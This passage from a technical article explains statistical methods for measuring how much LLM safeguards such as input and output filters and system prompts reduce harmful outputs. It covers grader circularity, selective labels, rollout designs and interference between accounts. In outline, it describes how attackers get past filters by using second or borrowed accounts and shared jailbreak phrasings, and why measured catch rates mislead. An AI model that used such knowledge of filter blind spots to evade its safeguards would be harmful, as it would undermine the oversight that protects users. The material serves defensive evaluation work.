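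Dasgupta and colleagues' notation assumes that treatments have no hidden versions. If the treatment is "fine-tuning", this assumption fails because each training run produces a slightly different model. If a developer has already chosen the model to deploy, the treatment is that one model. Variation between training runs then no longer affects the estimate, and the developer can make it as precise as they want by testing more prompts. To support a claim about the training method, researchers have to average over runs, as Lyu and colleagues did.

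### When the filter also keeps the score

The results of even a perfectly balanced experiment depend on the grader that decides which answers are harmful. Many teams have only one good harmfulness classifier and are tempted to use it as both the filter and the grader.

Suppose the same classifier serves as both filter and judge, and 1,000 attempts produce 100 harmful answers. The classifier flags 70 of these and 20 of the 900 harmless answers. Without the filter, the judge counts 90 breaches, a rate of 9%. With the filter on, the filter blocks those 90 answers, and the judge flags none of the rest because the same classifier has already passed them. The measured rate drops from 9% to zero, while the true rate drops from 10% to 3%. The measurement overstates the filter's effect by 2 percentage points, which is the classifier's false alarms as a share of all attempts. The error is worse for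 the share of harmful answers that get through, which appears to be zero but is actually 30%.

The estimates for the other safeguards are misleading too. With the filter on, the measured breach rate is zero with or without the system prompt, so the system prompt's leave-one-out effect is zero. The same is true of every other safeguard in the stack. A developer who trusted these results would conclude that only the filter was worth keeping.

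*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) tested all 48 combinations of four optional pieces of system prompt and three filter modes around a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Each combination received 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless requests. The same classifier served as both filter and judge, so any behaviour it mislabelled could be wrongly handled by the filter and then wrongly scored. The paper lists this double role among its limitations.

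In the published grid, going from no filter to the "mild" filter lowered the measured breach rate on malware requests by 0 to 12 points, depending on the system prompt. With 50 requests per cell, most of that spread could be chance. Averaging over all 16 system prompts reduces the influence of chance and gives a fall of 6.4 points. Picking the best of the 48 cells would increase that influence, because the cell with the best measured result is likely to have benefited from chance.

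However, the measured rates did not drop to zero. With no extra system prompt, the mild filter lowered the rate only from 48% to 44% on malware requests and from 98% to 90% on jailbreak prompts. This filter replaced every answer that scored 0.5 or more with a standard refusal. If the judge used the same cut-off, nearly every answer still counted as a breach must have been one of those refusals. The classifier scores the prompt and the answer together, so a malicious prompt could produce a high score even when the answer is a refusal. The measured rates would then understate the filter's effect, because many blocked attacks would count as successes. Despite its name, the "strict" mode blocked fewer answers than the mild one, because its threshold was 0.8.

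A separate judge avoids the circularity. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared each defence with an undefended baseline on 250 unsafe requests, used GPT-4o-mini to sort the answers into compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and checked 200 of the labels by hand. Gupta and Tanwisuth hid the system prompt and the request from their judge, so a prompt's purpose could not influence its verdicts.

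An independent judge still makes mistakes, and they matter more when breaches are rare. If it catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, at the same rates in every cell, the measured effect is (s − f) times the true one. With s = 0.90 and f = 0.02, the earlier filter, which lowers the breach rate from 2.25% to 1.50%, appears to lower it from 3.98% to 3.32%. The measured fall of 0.66 points is close to the true 0.75, but the filter appears to let through 83% of breaches instead of the true 67%, and more than half of the breaches counted with the filter on are false alarms. Labelling a random sample of answers by hand gives s and f, and dividing the measured fall by s − f corrects it. The sample has to cover every cell, since a system prompt may also change how often the judge errs.

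## Live tests and deployment logs

On the live product, developers can study how people react when a filter blocks them, which a saved set of prompts can't show. They can also study the real mix of requests, which may differ from the mix in the saved set. Web companies already study live products with A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users a changed version of a product and compare them with the rest. Large companies run hundreds of these tests at once. Each test usually assigns users independently of the others, so one person may be in dozens of tests, and together the tests form an unplanned factorial experiment.

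### Why most web tests barely interact

In 2023, Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* described a search for interactions in four products, each with hundreds of tests a day on millions of users. For one day per product, the company's analysts checked every pair of tests on every metric to see whether the effect of one test differed between the two arms of the other. This produced hundreds of thousands of p-values. Without interactions, these would spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the analysts looked for more tiny values than chance would produce. They found no such excess in three products. In the fourth, about 1 in 50,000 combinations of a test pair and a metric showed an interaction, and no significant effect reversed direction in any of those.

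The check could have missed small interactions. Monwhea Jeng, who wrote the post, gives the example of an effect that is 10% in one arm and 11% in the other. Jeng argues that this rarely matters, because Microsoft runs most tests only to decide whether to ship a feature.

Other companies have found more interactions. According to *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (2026), Abbasi and colleagues found significant interactions among a large proportion of concurrent tests at a major e-commerce company, and ignoring these interactions often made a change look better than it was. *Synthesizing Evidence* (2025) uses data from three overlapping tests on a short-video platform, where earlier research also found interactions.

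Safeguards are likely to interact more than typical web tests. Microsoft's example of two tests that can safely run together is one that reorders search results and one that changes the page design. Its example of an unsafe pair is one that turns an advertisement's text red and one that turns the background red, because together they make the text unreadable. Two filters are closer to the unsafe pair, because they read the same requests and try to prevent the same breaches. Filters that only block requests interact if they ever stop the same attempt.

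The size of the effect also matters more for safeguards. In the eight-configuration example, the filter prevented 320 breaches per thousand attempts on the unprotected model and 64 in the full stack. Either result is a reason to ship the filter, but after accounting for running costs and false refusals, the developer might ship it at 320 and not at 64.

A live test that finds no interaction may also be weak evidence that none exists. Detecting the 0.50-point interaction in the previous section took 104,000 harmful attempts. If one live request in a thousand is harmful, a live test would need 104 million requests to include that many.

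### LinkedIn's Multi-Experiment Analysis

*Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) describes how LinkedIn separates the effects of overlapping tests after they have run. A user triggers a test by reaching the part of the product that it changes. With two tests, the analyst first sorts users into four regions: those who triggered both, only the first, only the second, or neither. The analyst then excludes the last group because neither change could have affected them.

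Within each region, the analyst subtracts the average outcome in the baseline cell from the average in the cell of interest, then combines the differences:

effect = Σ wᵣ(Ȳₜ,ᵣ − Ȳ_c,ᵣ).

Here Ȳₜ,ᵣ and Ȳ_c,ᵣ are the two averages in region r, and wᵣ is that region's share of the users in the comparison. To estimate the effect of launching both changes, the analyst compares users who got both with users who got neither in the region where users triggered both tests. In each of the other two regions, only one change is relevant, so the analyst compares that test's treatment and control groups.

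The method can also estimate the effect of the second change given that the first has shipped. Among users who triggered both tests, the analyst keeps only those who got the first change and compares those who got the second with those who didn't. The analyst makes the same comparison among users who triggered only the second test, excludes those who triggered only the first, and recalculates the weights for the two remaining groups. When several safeguards are deployed together, estimating the effect of one given that all the others are on gives its leave-one-out effect.

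One LinkedIn team tested five messages and three layouts on a page that leads to subscriptions. Of the affected users, 58.5% triggered both tests, 32.3% only the layout test and 9.1% only the message test. The weights for the layout's conditional effect are therefore 0.644 for users who triggered both tests and 0.356 for those who triggered only the layout test. When the layout test was analysed by itself, the best layout raised conversions by 26.2%, averaged over the messages users saw. With the original message, the increase was 48.6%.

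The best message raised conversions by 62.3% with the original layout, and the two changes together raised them by 96.0%. The new layout therefore added 33.7% of the baseline once the best message was in place, less than it added to the original page. (LinkedIn transformed the metric before publishing, so these figures are not literal conversion rates.)

The method requires that one test's treatment does not change who triggers another. Hosseini calls this Arm-Trigger Invariance and writes it as

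P(S | do(A = a)) = P(S),

where S records which tests a user triggers and A records the arms assigned to that user. Setting the arms must leave the distribution of S unchanged. In one pair of notification tests at LinkedIn, 4% of the first test's control group triggered the second test, compared with 21% of its treatment group. Comparing users who triggered both would then mix the effect of the treatment with a difference in who was there. LinkedIn's software checks for such violations automatically, and it raised a flag in about 4% of some 50 analyses that the company audited.

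### When an input filter comes first

An input filter violates this condition by design, because it stops some requests from going further. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Amazon's filtering service for AI models discards the model's response whenever the input filter intervenes, so the output filter never checks it.

Suppose 100 harmful requests arrive, and the model would answer all of them harmfully. Sixty are easy to catch and 40 are hard. The output filter catches every easy one and 10 of the hard ones, while the input filter blocks exactly the easy ones. The number of breaches in each configuration is:

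| | Output filter off | Output filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter off | 100 | 30 |
| Input filter on | 40 | 30 |

Without the input filter, the output filter catches 70 of the 100 requests that reach it. With the input filter on, the same output filter catches 10 of 40, or 25%. A developer who saw its catch rate fall after launching the input filter might wrongly conclude that the output filter had broken, or replace it with a product whose vendor measured a 60% catch rate on unfiltered requests.

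The 25% figure still accurately describes how the output filter performs on the requests that now reach it. Turning the filter off would add 10 breaches per hundred attempts, which is its leave-one-out effect.

Multi-Experiment Analysis gives the wrong answer here if the developer counts a request as triggering the output filter's test only when it reaches that filter. Among requests assigned to have the output filter off, every one that reaches the filter's position in the stack ends in a breach, whether the input filter is on or off. The input filter therefore appears to do nothing, although it stops 60 breaches per hundred attempts. The requests it blocks fall in a separate region, which has no control group because nothing is blocked when the input filter is off. LinkedIn's check would catch this mistake, since 60% of harmful requests fail to trigger the output test with the input filter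 on and none fail with it off.

The better approach is to assign each filter to be on or off when a request arrives, then count the final outcome of every request, including those that never reach the output filter. This gives the four numbers in the table, from which the developer can calculate every effect of both filters. On live traffic, however, nobody knows in advance which requests are harmful, and a blocked request leaves no answer to grade.

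### Outcomes missing because of earlier decisions

Bail data have the same gap, because a court can observe failures to return only among the defendants a judge releases. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) used such data to compare judges with predictive models. The title is their name for the difficulty of evaluating a new decision rule when earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone could observe.

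*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives an example from lending. If an AI system would reject an applicant whom a loan officer approved, the lender can check whether that borrower repaid. But if the system would approve an applicant whom the officer rejected, there is no repayment record.

The same reasoning gives a range for the number of breaches under a new input filter tested on an old filter's logs. Suppose the new filter would allow 9,750 of 10,000 logged requests. The old filter allowed 9,700 of those 9,750, and 20 of the 9,700 ended in breaches. It blocked the other 50, so their outcomes are unknown. The new filter would have led to between 20 and 70 breaches. The width of this range depends only on the number of requests that the old filter blocked but the new one would allow.

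Data from a second live filter can narrow the range. D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for a randomised trial of two live systems. Suppose a second filter handled a similar set of 10,000 requests, of which the new filter would again allow 9,750. Of those 9,750, 35 ended in breaches, 9,670 ended harmlessly and 45 have unknown outcomes, which gives a range of 35 to 80 breaches. In the first set, 9,680 of the 9,750 ended harmlessly, which leaves at most 70 breaches. Ignoring sampling error, both limits apply to the new filter, so the combined range is 35 to 70.

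Unlike lenders, AI developers can send the blocked requests to a private copy of the model and grade the answers without releasing them. This fills in most of the missing outcomes for single requests. It works less well for conversations, because nobody knows what the user would have written after reading the answer.

Human review can also record outcomes for some kinds of answers more often than others. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) relates this problem of selective labels to verification bias in medicine, where doctors confirm a diagnosis in only some of the patients they test. Suppose a filter flags 70 of 100 harmful answers, and reviewers read every flagged answer but only a tenth of the others. They would find 70 harmful answers that the filter flagged and about three that it missed, which suggests a catch rate of 96%. Counting each unflagged answer they reviewed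 ten times corrects the estimate to 70%, provided they chose that tenth at random. The corrected estimate is imprecise because it depends on how many of the 30 missed answers were in the sample.

### Requests that would get through either way

A closely related problem arises in medical trials when patients die. Rubin, in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, discusses a trial of a drug's effect on quality of life in which some patients die before assessment. As *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* explains, the outcome for those patients is undefined rather than unrecorded. Comparing survivors in the two groups can mislead, because a drug that keeps very frail patients alive may lower the survivors' average quality of life even if it makes nobody's life worse.

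Principal stratification groups patients by whether they would survive with the drug and whether they would survive without it. Researchers can then define the drug's effect on quality of life among those who would survive in both cases.

For the two filters, "survival" means reaching the output filter. The 40 hard requests reach it whether the input filter is on or off, while the 60 easy ones reach it only when the input filter is off. The output filter catches 25% of the hard requests and all of the easy ones, so its overall catch rate without the input filter is the weighted average, 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 100% = 70%. Adding the input filter does not change the output filter's catch rate on the hard requests.

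Researchers usually can't tell which group a patient belongs to. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* assumes monotonicity, which means the treatment never causes a death. Every survivor in the control group would then survive either way, while the survivors in the treatment group can also include people who would have died without the treatment. A similar property holds in the opposite direction for an input filter that only blocks requests, because any request that reaches the output filter with the input filter on would also have reached it with the input filter off.

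A developer can separate the mixture by running the input filter on the remaining requests and recording which ones it would have blocked. This stops working if users respond to blocks, because someone may send a reworded request that they wouldn't have sent without the input filter. In that case, the developer should compare whole accounts or attack campaigns instead of single requests.

### Logs from a launch to everyone

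Developers often launch a safeguard to every user and look at the logs afterwards. This can mislead them because safeguards are often added in response to a rise in attacks. Suppose a newly published attack pushes harmful outputs from their usual 80 a week to 200. The developer adds a filter, and the next week's total is 100. If interest in the attack was already fading and the total would have dropped to 120 anyway, the filter prevented 20 harmful outputs that week, but comparing the two weeks would suggest it prevented 100. A filter launched early in a wave of attacks could appear to cause harm, because harmful outputs might keep rising after the launch.

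Other changes may happen at the same time. AWS periodically updates the models behind its filters, and these updates apply automatically, so customers' logs may change even when their settings haven't. Model changes can also affect more controlled comparisons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two of Anthropic's filter systems using paid attackers, but the newer system guarded Claude Opus 4 and the older one Claude Sonnet 3.7. The researchers argue that this made little difference, because earlier work found that such a system's resistance to attack depends mainly on the classifier. But the comparison can't separate the filter's effect from the model's.

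Logs also contain no direct evidence about configurations that never ran. If a filter has only run on fine-tuned models, the logs can't show what it does without fine-tuning. An analyst can still estimate that effect with a regression that omits interactions, but this assumes that the filter has the same effect with and without fine-tuning.

### What before-and-after comparisons and rollouts assume

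A before-and-after comparison assumes that the breach rate would have stayed the same without the safeguard. A short window around the launch makes this more plausible, but it can miss a later rise in breaches because attackers may need several weeks to adjust.

Difference-in-differences relaxes the assumption by using a group that didn't get the safeguard. The effect is estimated as

(treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before).

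Suppose a developer adds a filter to its chat app but not to its programming interface, which other companies use to build products. Weekly harmful outputs fall from 100 to 60 in the app and from 40 to 20 on the interface. The estimated effect is (60 − 100) − (20 − 40) = −20, so the filter appears to prevent 20 harmful outputs a week. This estimate relies on the parallel trends assumption, which here means that the app's total would also have fallen by 20 without the filter.

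Without the filter, harmful outputs might instead have fallen by the same percentage in the app as on the interface. They halved on the interface, so they would have fallen to 50 in the app. There were 60, so under this assumption the filter appears to have caused 10 extra. The two assumptions give effects in opposite directions, and the developer can't tell which is right from a single period before the launch. Data from several earlier periods would help, because the developer could check whether the two totals used to change by the same number or by the same percentage.

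A staggered rollout gives the safeguard to some accounts or regions earlier than others. At each stage, the developer compares those that have just received it with those still waiting. This comparison assumes that the rollout order is unrelated to how breach rates would have changed without the safeguard. The developer can ensure this by choosing the order at random. The comparison also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour in anticipation of the launch.

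Accounts that already have the safeguard make a poor comparison group if its effect changes over time. Suppose a filter prevents 20 harmful outputs per thousand attempts at first, but only 5 after attackers adjust. The developer launches it in region A, and then in region B a month later. Between those dates, harmful outputs in A rise by 15 per thousand. Region B then gets the filter, and its rate falls by 20. Using A as the comparison for B gives −20 − 15 = −35, which overstates the filter's initial effect by three quarters. Some common regressions make such comparisons implicitly. The developer can avoid this by using only regions that don't have the filter yet as comparisons, and by leaving a small random group without it for as long as the risk allows. However, attackers who learn a workaround in one region may use it in the next as soon as the filter launches there.

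### Direct effects when accounts affect one another

These comparisons usually also assume that one account's filter doesn't affect what happens on another account. Owusu and Avila Márquez (2026), in *Causal Identification under Interference*, worked out what the standard formulas measure when it does. They write a unit's outcome as Yᵢ(dᵢ, d₋ᵢ), where dᵢ is its own treatment and d₋ᵢ lists everyone else's. The direct effect on unit i is

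Yᵢ(1, d₋ᵢ) − Yᵢ(0, d₋ᵢ).

This is the change from treating unit i while all other treatments stay the same. For four common research designs, including difference-in-differences and comparisons that adjust for observed characteristics, they prove that

standard formula = average direct effect + bias.

Each term of the bias is the product of how much other units' treatments matter and how much those treatments differ between the two groups being compared. The bias is therefore zero if a unit's own assignment carries no information about other units' assignments, however strongly the units affect one another. This holds even if the analyst doesn't know which units affect which. It requires that units with the same observed characteristics be equally likely to get the treatment, and that each design's usual assumptions hold in a form that allows for interference.

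When assignments depend on one another, the bias can be small or very large. Owusu and Avila Márquez simulated a study of temporary-agency jobs in Italy, with a true direct effect of 0.18 on the probability of later holding a permanent contract. The bias was zero with independent assignments and 0.012 when whole postcode areas took up the jobs together. It rose to 0.158, nearly doubling the estimate, when a strong regional shock affected everyone's take-up. Real data usually can't show which situation applies, because they contain only one set of assignments. The researchers therefore calculate how much dependence would overturn a study's conclusion.

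Flipping a separate coin for each account to decide whether it gets the filter meets the independence condition. Launching the filter to everyone at once violates the condition completely, because either every account has the filter or none does. The logs then never include a filtered account among unfiltered ones, or the reverse, so they can't be used to estimate the direct effect. Launching the filter across a whole app also violates the condition, because all the accounts in that app get it together.

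If the developer can rule out other causes of the change, a before-and-after comparison of a full launch estimates a different quantity, the effect of filtering everyone instead of no one. The launch decision depends on this effect, and the direct effect can be a poor substitute for it. In the first section's example, attackers moved to the unfiltered accounts and the total number of harmful outputs didn't change. If the developer chose the filtered accounts by coin flip, the difference of 80 harmful outputs per thousand accounts is still a correct estimate of the average direct effect with half of the accounts filtered. But the test doesn't predict the effect of a full launch, which would leave no unfiltered accounts.

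### Running a filter silently

Developers can learn a good deal about a filter through silent running, also called shadow deployment, in which the filter classifies live traffic and logs the results but takes no action. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" that works this way and lets customers try different settings and look for mistakes without affecting their users.

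Cunningham and colleagues ran Anthropic's newer filter system silently on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. A probe that needs little compute screened every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a classifier that needs more. The whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic. The researchers compare this with 0.38% for the system that Anthropic published in 2025. But their own version of that older design flagged only 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the drop probably came from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds or a different mix of requests.

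A flag rate doesn't measure how many flagged exchanges were harmless or how many harmful ones the system missed. Reviewers can estimate how many were harmless by reading a sample of flagged exchanges, but it is harder to estimate how many harmful ones were missed because harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged exchanges and find nothing harmful. The true rate of harmful exchanges among unflagged ones could still be as high as about 0.03%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. If the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, and every flagged exchange was harmful, it might still be catching only 0.05/(0.05 + 0.03), or about 63%, of the harmful ones.

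The classifier's verdicts also come from a selected sample, because it receives only the 5.5% of exchanges that the probe passes on. To measure what the classifier would catch without the probe, the developer would also have to send it a random sample of the other 94.5%.

Silent running is a good way to estimate what a new filter would add to an existing stack. If reviewers find that 40 harmful answers per million requests get past the current safeguards, and the silent filter flagged 10 of those, then adding it would have prevented 10 per million on the same traffic. This is a fixed-attack effect, because attackers have no reason to adjust to a filter that doesn't block them. Legitimate users also see no refusals from it, so they don't rephrase their requests or complain. Conversations continue past the point where an active filter would have interrupted them, so ten flags in one conversation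 might have been a single block, after which the user gave up.

Silent mode works less well for safeguards that change the answer. A developer can't test a new system prompt on an answer the model has already written, but can have a private copy of the model answer the same request with that prompt. Switching an existing filter to silent mode would release the harmful answers it now blocks, so the developer can replay the blocked requests in private instead.

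To measure how users respond, the developer has to let the filter act on some of them. In one design, the developer runs the filter on every account and, when an account gets its first flag, randomly decides whether to block that account's flagged answers from then on. The first flag comes before any block on that account, so blocking can't change who enters the comparison, as long as accounts don't affect one another. Leaving out accounts that are never flagged removes much of the noise. The drawback is that the developer knowingly releases flagged answers to the comparison group, which may be acceptable for spam but not for instructions for making a nerve agent.

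## Effects that spread between requests, users and agents

Randomly blocking some accounts gives a fair comparison only if accounts don't affect one another, which isn't true if even one attacker has two accounts.

Suppose a developer puts a filter on the accounts of 500 attackers chosen at random from 1,000. Attempts succeed 10% of the time without the filter and 2% of the time with it. Each attacker makes one attempt per account. But 300 of the filtered attackers then open a second account, which the filter doesn't cover, and try again there.

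The filtered accounts produce 10 breaches, the accounts in the unfiltered half produce 50, and the second accounts, which are also unfiltered, produce 30. Dividing the 80 unfiltered breaches by the 500 attackers in the unfiltered half gives a breach rate of 16%, against 2% with the filter, so the filter appears to lower the rate by 14 points. A full launch would lower it by only 8 points, from 10% to 2%, because attackers would have no unfiltered accounts to turn to.

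The 14-point effect uses the wrong denominator, because the 80 breaches involve 800 accounts. Dividing by 800 gives 10% and an effect of 8 points, which happens to be right for a full launch. A developer who could trace the second accounts to their owners would attribute 40 of the same 90 breaches to the 500 filtered attackers, giving a breach rate of 8% and an effect of 2 points.

Even the 8-point estimate is right only if attackers give up once every new account has the filter. If 600 of the 1,000 tried again through a filtered second account, they would add 12 breaches, and the launch would lower the breach rate by only 6.8 points.

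### Direct, indirect, total and overall effects

Hudgens and Halloran defined four effects for vaccine trials in which people infect one another. Their setting has several separate groups, such as villages, and assumes partial interference: people can affect others in their own group but nobody outside it. Jia, Boyer and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes*, restate the definitions. Let Ȳ(a; α) be the average outcome among people with treatment a (1 for treated, 0 for untreated) in a group where a share α is treated, and let Ȳ(α) be the average over the whole group. For a rise in coverage from α to α′, the effects are:

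- direct: Ȳ(0; α′) − Ȳ(1; α′)
- indirect: Ȳ(0; α) − Ȳ(0; α′)
- total: Ȳ(0; α) − Ȳ(1; α′)
- overall: Ȳ(α) − Ȳ(α′)

The direct effect compares treated and untreated people in the same group. The indirect effect is what untreated people gain when more of their group gets the treatment. The total effect is the sum of the two, and the overall effect is the change for the average member of the group.

The table applies these to a rise in the filter's coverage from none to half. In the first column, the developer counts each breach against the attacker who made it. In the second, the 300 attackers borrow accounts from people in the unfiltered half instead of opening new ones, and the developer counts breaches by account.

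| | Second accounts, counted by attacker | Borrowed accounts, counted by account |
|---|---|---|
| Breach rate without the filter | 10% | 16% |
| Breach rate with the filter | 8% | 2% |
| Direct effect | 2 points | 14 points |
| Indirect effect | 0 | −6 points |
| Total effect | 2 points | 8 points |
| Overall effect | 1 point | 1 point |

The overall effect is the same in both columns because the attackers cause 90 breaches instead of 100 in each. At full coverage the overall effect is 8 points, so the first half of the coverage adds 1 point and the second half adds 7. The direct effect is undefined at full coverage because nobody is left without the filter.

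A developer who ran only the half-covered trial could calculate only the direct effect. To calculate the other three effects, the developer would also need the breach rate at zero coverage, which means observing a second group that the first can't affect.

Many studies of COVID-19 vaccination had data on only one population. According to Jia and colleagues, these studies typically multiplied the direct effect by the number of people vaccinated and treated the result as a lower bound on the deaths prevented, because vaccines also protect the unvaccinated. Jia and colleagues simulated epidemics and found that the number of deaths prevented can fall below this bound, for instance when the disease becomes more transmissible over time. For the borrowed accounts, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 500 × 14% = 70 breaches prevented, but the filter prevented only 10.

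This pattern also occurs in real experiments. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial by Haushofer and Shapiro that gave grants of about $400 to half of the households in randomly chosen Kenyan villages. Three years later, recipients were consuming $235 a month, their neighbours without a grant $188, and households in villages without any grants $217. The direct effect was a gain of $47, the indirect effect a loss of $29, and the total effect a gain of only $18. Average consumption in the villages with grants was $211, so the overall effect was a loss of $6. Aronow and colleagues note that a trial covering half of the households may not show what would happen if every household got the money.

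### Evidence for the channels

A safeguard on one account could affect another if the same person has both. Attackers could also share a phrasing that defeats the filter. More people look for such a phrasing when more accounts have the filter, so a filter that works well in a trial on 1% of accounts might work less well after a full launch. Both effects are plausible, but they are conjectures here.

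Shared training data is a documented way for effects to spread between users of recommendation systems. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) describe a field experiment that tested recommending more recently published content. Users in the control group also started to consume more of it, although their algorithm's rules had stayed the same. The experimenters attributed this to training, because both algorithms learned from the behaviour of all users. They had assigned whole countries to treatment or control, so influence between friends is an unlikely explanation.

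Sharing data can even make the worse algorithm look better. A recommendation algorithm has to explore, meaning it tries options of uncertain value to learn about them. Only the algorithm that explores bears the losses from doing so, but both algorithms learn from the result. In the mathematical model that Li and colleagues study, an algorithm that explores too little does badly alone but very well in a shared trial, because it learns from the other's exploration. The estimated difference then has the wrong sign. If the worse algorithm instead explores too much, the sign stays correct.

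Filters retrained during a trial could have the same problem, though this is an extrapolation from recommenders. Suppose the new filter delays doubtful requests and sends them to human reviewers, while the old one never does. If both retrain on the reviewers' labels, the old filter may score better in the comparison because it improves without causing any delays, even though it would stop improving without the new filter.

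Training each filter only on its own arm's data stops the arms from affecting each other through training, but each filter then learns from less data and the developer has to maintain two training pipelines. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes a compromise in which a separate model estimates how likely each data point is to come from either arm, and each algorithm uses these probabilities to weight the data in training. Li and colleagues suggest a check that needs no change to training, in which the company gradually gives the apparent winner more traffic. If overall performance gets worse, the trial probably picked the wrong one.

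A filter could also affect other users through a third channel, the batches in which servers process many users' requests together. Blocking some requests changes the batches in which the rest run, which can change the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round at each step, a different order can change the last digits of the result. A model that is almost equally likely to refuse or answer may then switch from one to the other. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this batch effect as a primary reason why identical requests get different answers.

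Batching seems to have a small effect on refusals. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested the same prompts under different batch conditions on three small models. Automated scoring suggested that 0.51% of the safety results changed, but a manual review of 63 candidates found only 17 real changes, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. In a rerun of 55 candidates, 22 changed again with standard software, but none changed with software that makes each result independent of the batch. This is good evidence that batching caused the changes.

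Most of these tests changed how the server batched requests, whereas interference between users depends on which other requests are in the batch. Kadadekar tested this separately and found no average effect, but the test could detect only effects of 4.7 points or more, and it confirmed that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. The few changes were mostly towards unsafe answers (28 of 31). In a larger study of 15 models under different batch conditions, changes towards refusal were twice as common as changes towards compliance. A developer measuring a filter's effect in whole points can probably ignore the effects of batching, but one measuring tenths of a point should test with the product's batch settings.

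*Safety in Batches?* (2026) studies batch prompting, in which a caller puts several questions into one prompt to save money. The same harmful intent can lead to a safe or an unsafe outcome depending on the other questions in the prompt. This would be interference between users only if an application put different users' questions into one prompt.

### What the difference in means still estimates

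The average direct effect, which comes from changing one unit's treatment while all the others stay the same, can differ from one assignment of treatments to another. Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, therefore average it over all the assignments that the experiment could have produced:

EATE = E[(1/n) Σ (yᵢ(1; Z₋ᵢ) − yᵢ(0; Z₋ᵢ))].

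Here Z₋ᵢ stands for the treatments of all units other than i, and EATE for expected average treatment effect. Sävje and colleagues prove that in a large experiment that assigns treatment by independent coin flips, the difference in means is close to the EATE as long as the typical unit affects few enough others.

The EATE for the borrowed accounts is 14 points, which would be a reasonable guide to the effect at 55% coverage but not at full launch. Sävje and colleagues cite a proof that, under similar conditions, no estimator reliably recovers the effect of treating everyone instead of no one, even if the analyst knows who affects whom.

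The usual confidence intervals may be too narrow. If one attacker posts a working phrasing and 50 accounts use it, all 50 breaches depend on one event, but the standard formula treats them as independent. Sävje and colleagues propose wider intervals based on measures of possible interference. They also show that randomising in pairs can make the estimate unstable. If a developer pairs similar accounts and filters one of each pair, an attacker who controls both accounts in a pair always has an unfiltered one to use.

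### Exposure mappings and the Horvitz–Thompson estimator

To estimate anything beyond the EATE, an analyst has to make assumptions about who affects whom. With 1,000 accounts there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible assignments, and each account could have a different outcome under each one. An exposure mapping reduces these assignments to a few conditions. Aronow and Samii developed the method in 2017, following work by Charles Manski and others.

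Aronow and colleagues give an example with four conditions, based on whether a person gets the treatment and whether at least one of their contacts does. For accounts, the conditions could be:

- filtered, with every linked account also filtered
- filtered, with at least one linked account unfiltered
- unfiltered, with every linked account filtered
- unfiltered, with at least one linked account unfiltered

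The mapping assumes that nothing else about the assignment affects an account's outcome. For example, an account in the first condition is assumed to have the same outcome however the thousands of accounts it has no link to are assigned.

Coin flips don't give every account the same chance of each condition. An account with no links is in the first condition half of the time, while an account with two linked accounts is there only an eighth of the time, because all three coins have to come up "filtered". Simply averaging the fully filtered accounts would therefore give too much weight to those with few links. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects this by dividing each outcome by the probability of observing it. As Han, Bojinov and Basse (2021), in *Population Interference In Panel Experiments*, write it for a comparison of conditions k and k′,

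estimate = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ × [1(Hᵢ = k)/πᵢ(k) − 1(Hᵢ = k′)/πᵢ(k′)].

Hᵢ is the condition that unit i ended up in, πᵢ(k) is the probability under the design that unit i ends up in condition k, and 1(·) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 1,000 accounts have no links and 1,000 have two. If the filter covered everyone, 1% of the unlinked accounts and 9% of the linked ones would have a breach, an average of 5%. The coin flips would put about 500 unlinked accounts and 125 linked ones in the fully filtered condition. Their unweighted average breach rate would be 2.6%. Weighting the unlinked accounts by 2 and the linked ones by 8 gives (500 × 1% × 2 + 125 × 9% × 8)/2,000 = 5%.

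The estimator is accurate only if the mapping is accurate. Suppose each attacker has three linked accounts but the developer knows of only two. Then, for half of the accounts that seem fully filtered, the attacker has an unfiltered account to fall back on. If the breach rate is 12% for attackers with such an account and 2% for those without one, the estimate for full coverage will be 7% instead of 2%, and more data would not reduce this error.

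A mapping of who affects whom is easy to get wrong. Aronow and colleagues discuss an anti-bullying programme in New Jersey schools whose analysis depended on a map of students' friendships. If the programme also affected friends of friends, an analysis that assumed it reached only friends could be biased. They also cite Manski's warning that common shocks can affect outcomes in ways that an intuitive mapping misses. Ohnishi, Karmakar and Sabbaghi (2023), in *Degree of Interference*, point out that a wrong mapping can also distort the estimated margin of error. They propose learning the pattern of interference from the data instead, but this relies on a statistical model that could also be wrong.

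### The cost of many neighbours

A cautious analyst might include every account that could possibly matter. Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin (2026), in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference*, confirm that extra neighbours don't make the mapping invalid, while missing ones do. But the extra neighbours have a cost. If d neighbours can affect an account, the chance that a coin-flip design puts the account and all of its neighbours in the same chosen state is 1/2ᵈ⁺¹. The inverse of this probability, which is the weight in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, doubles with every neighbour:

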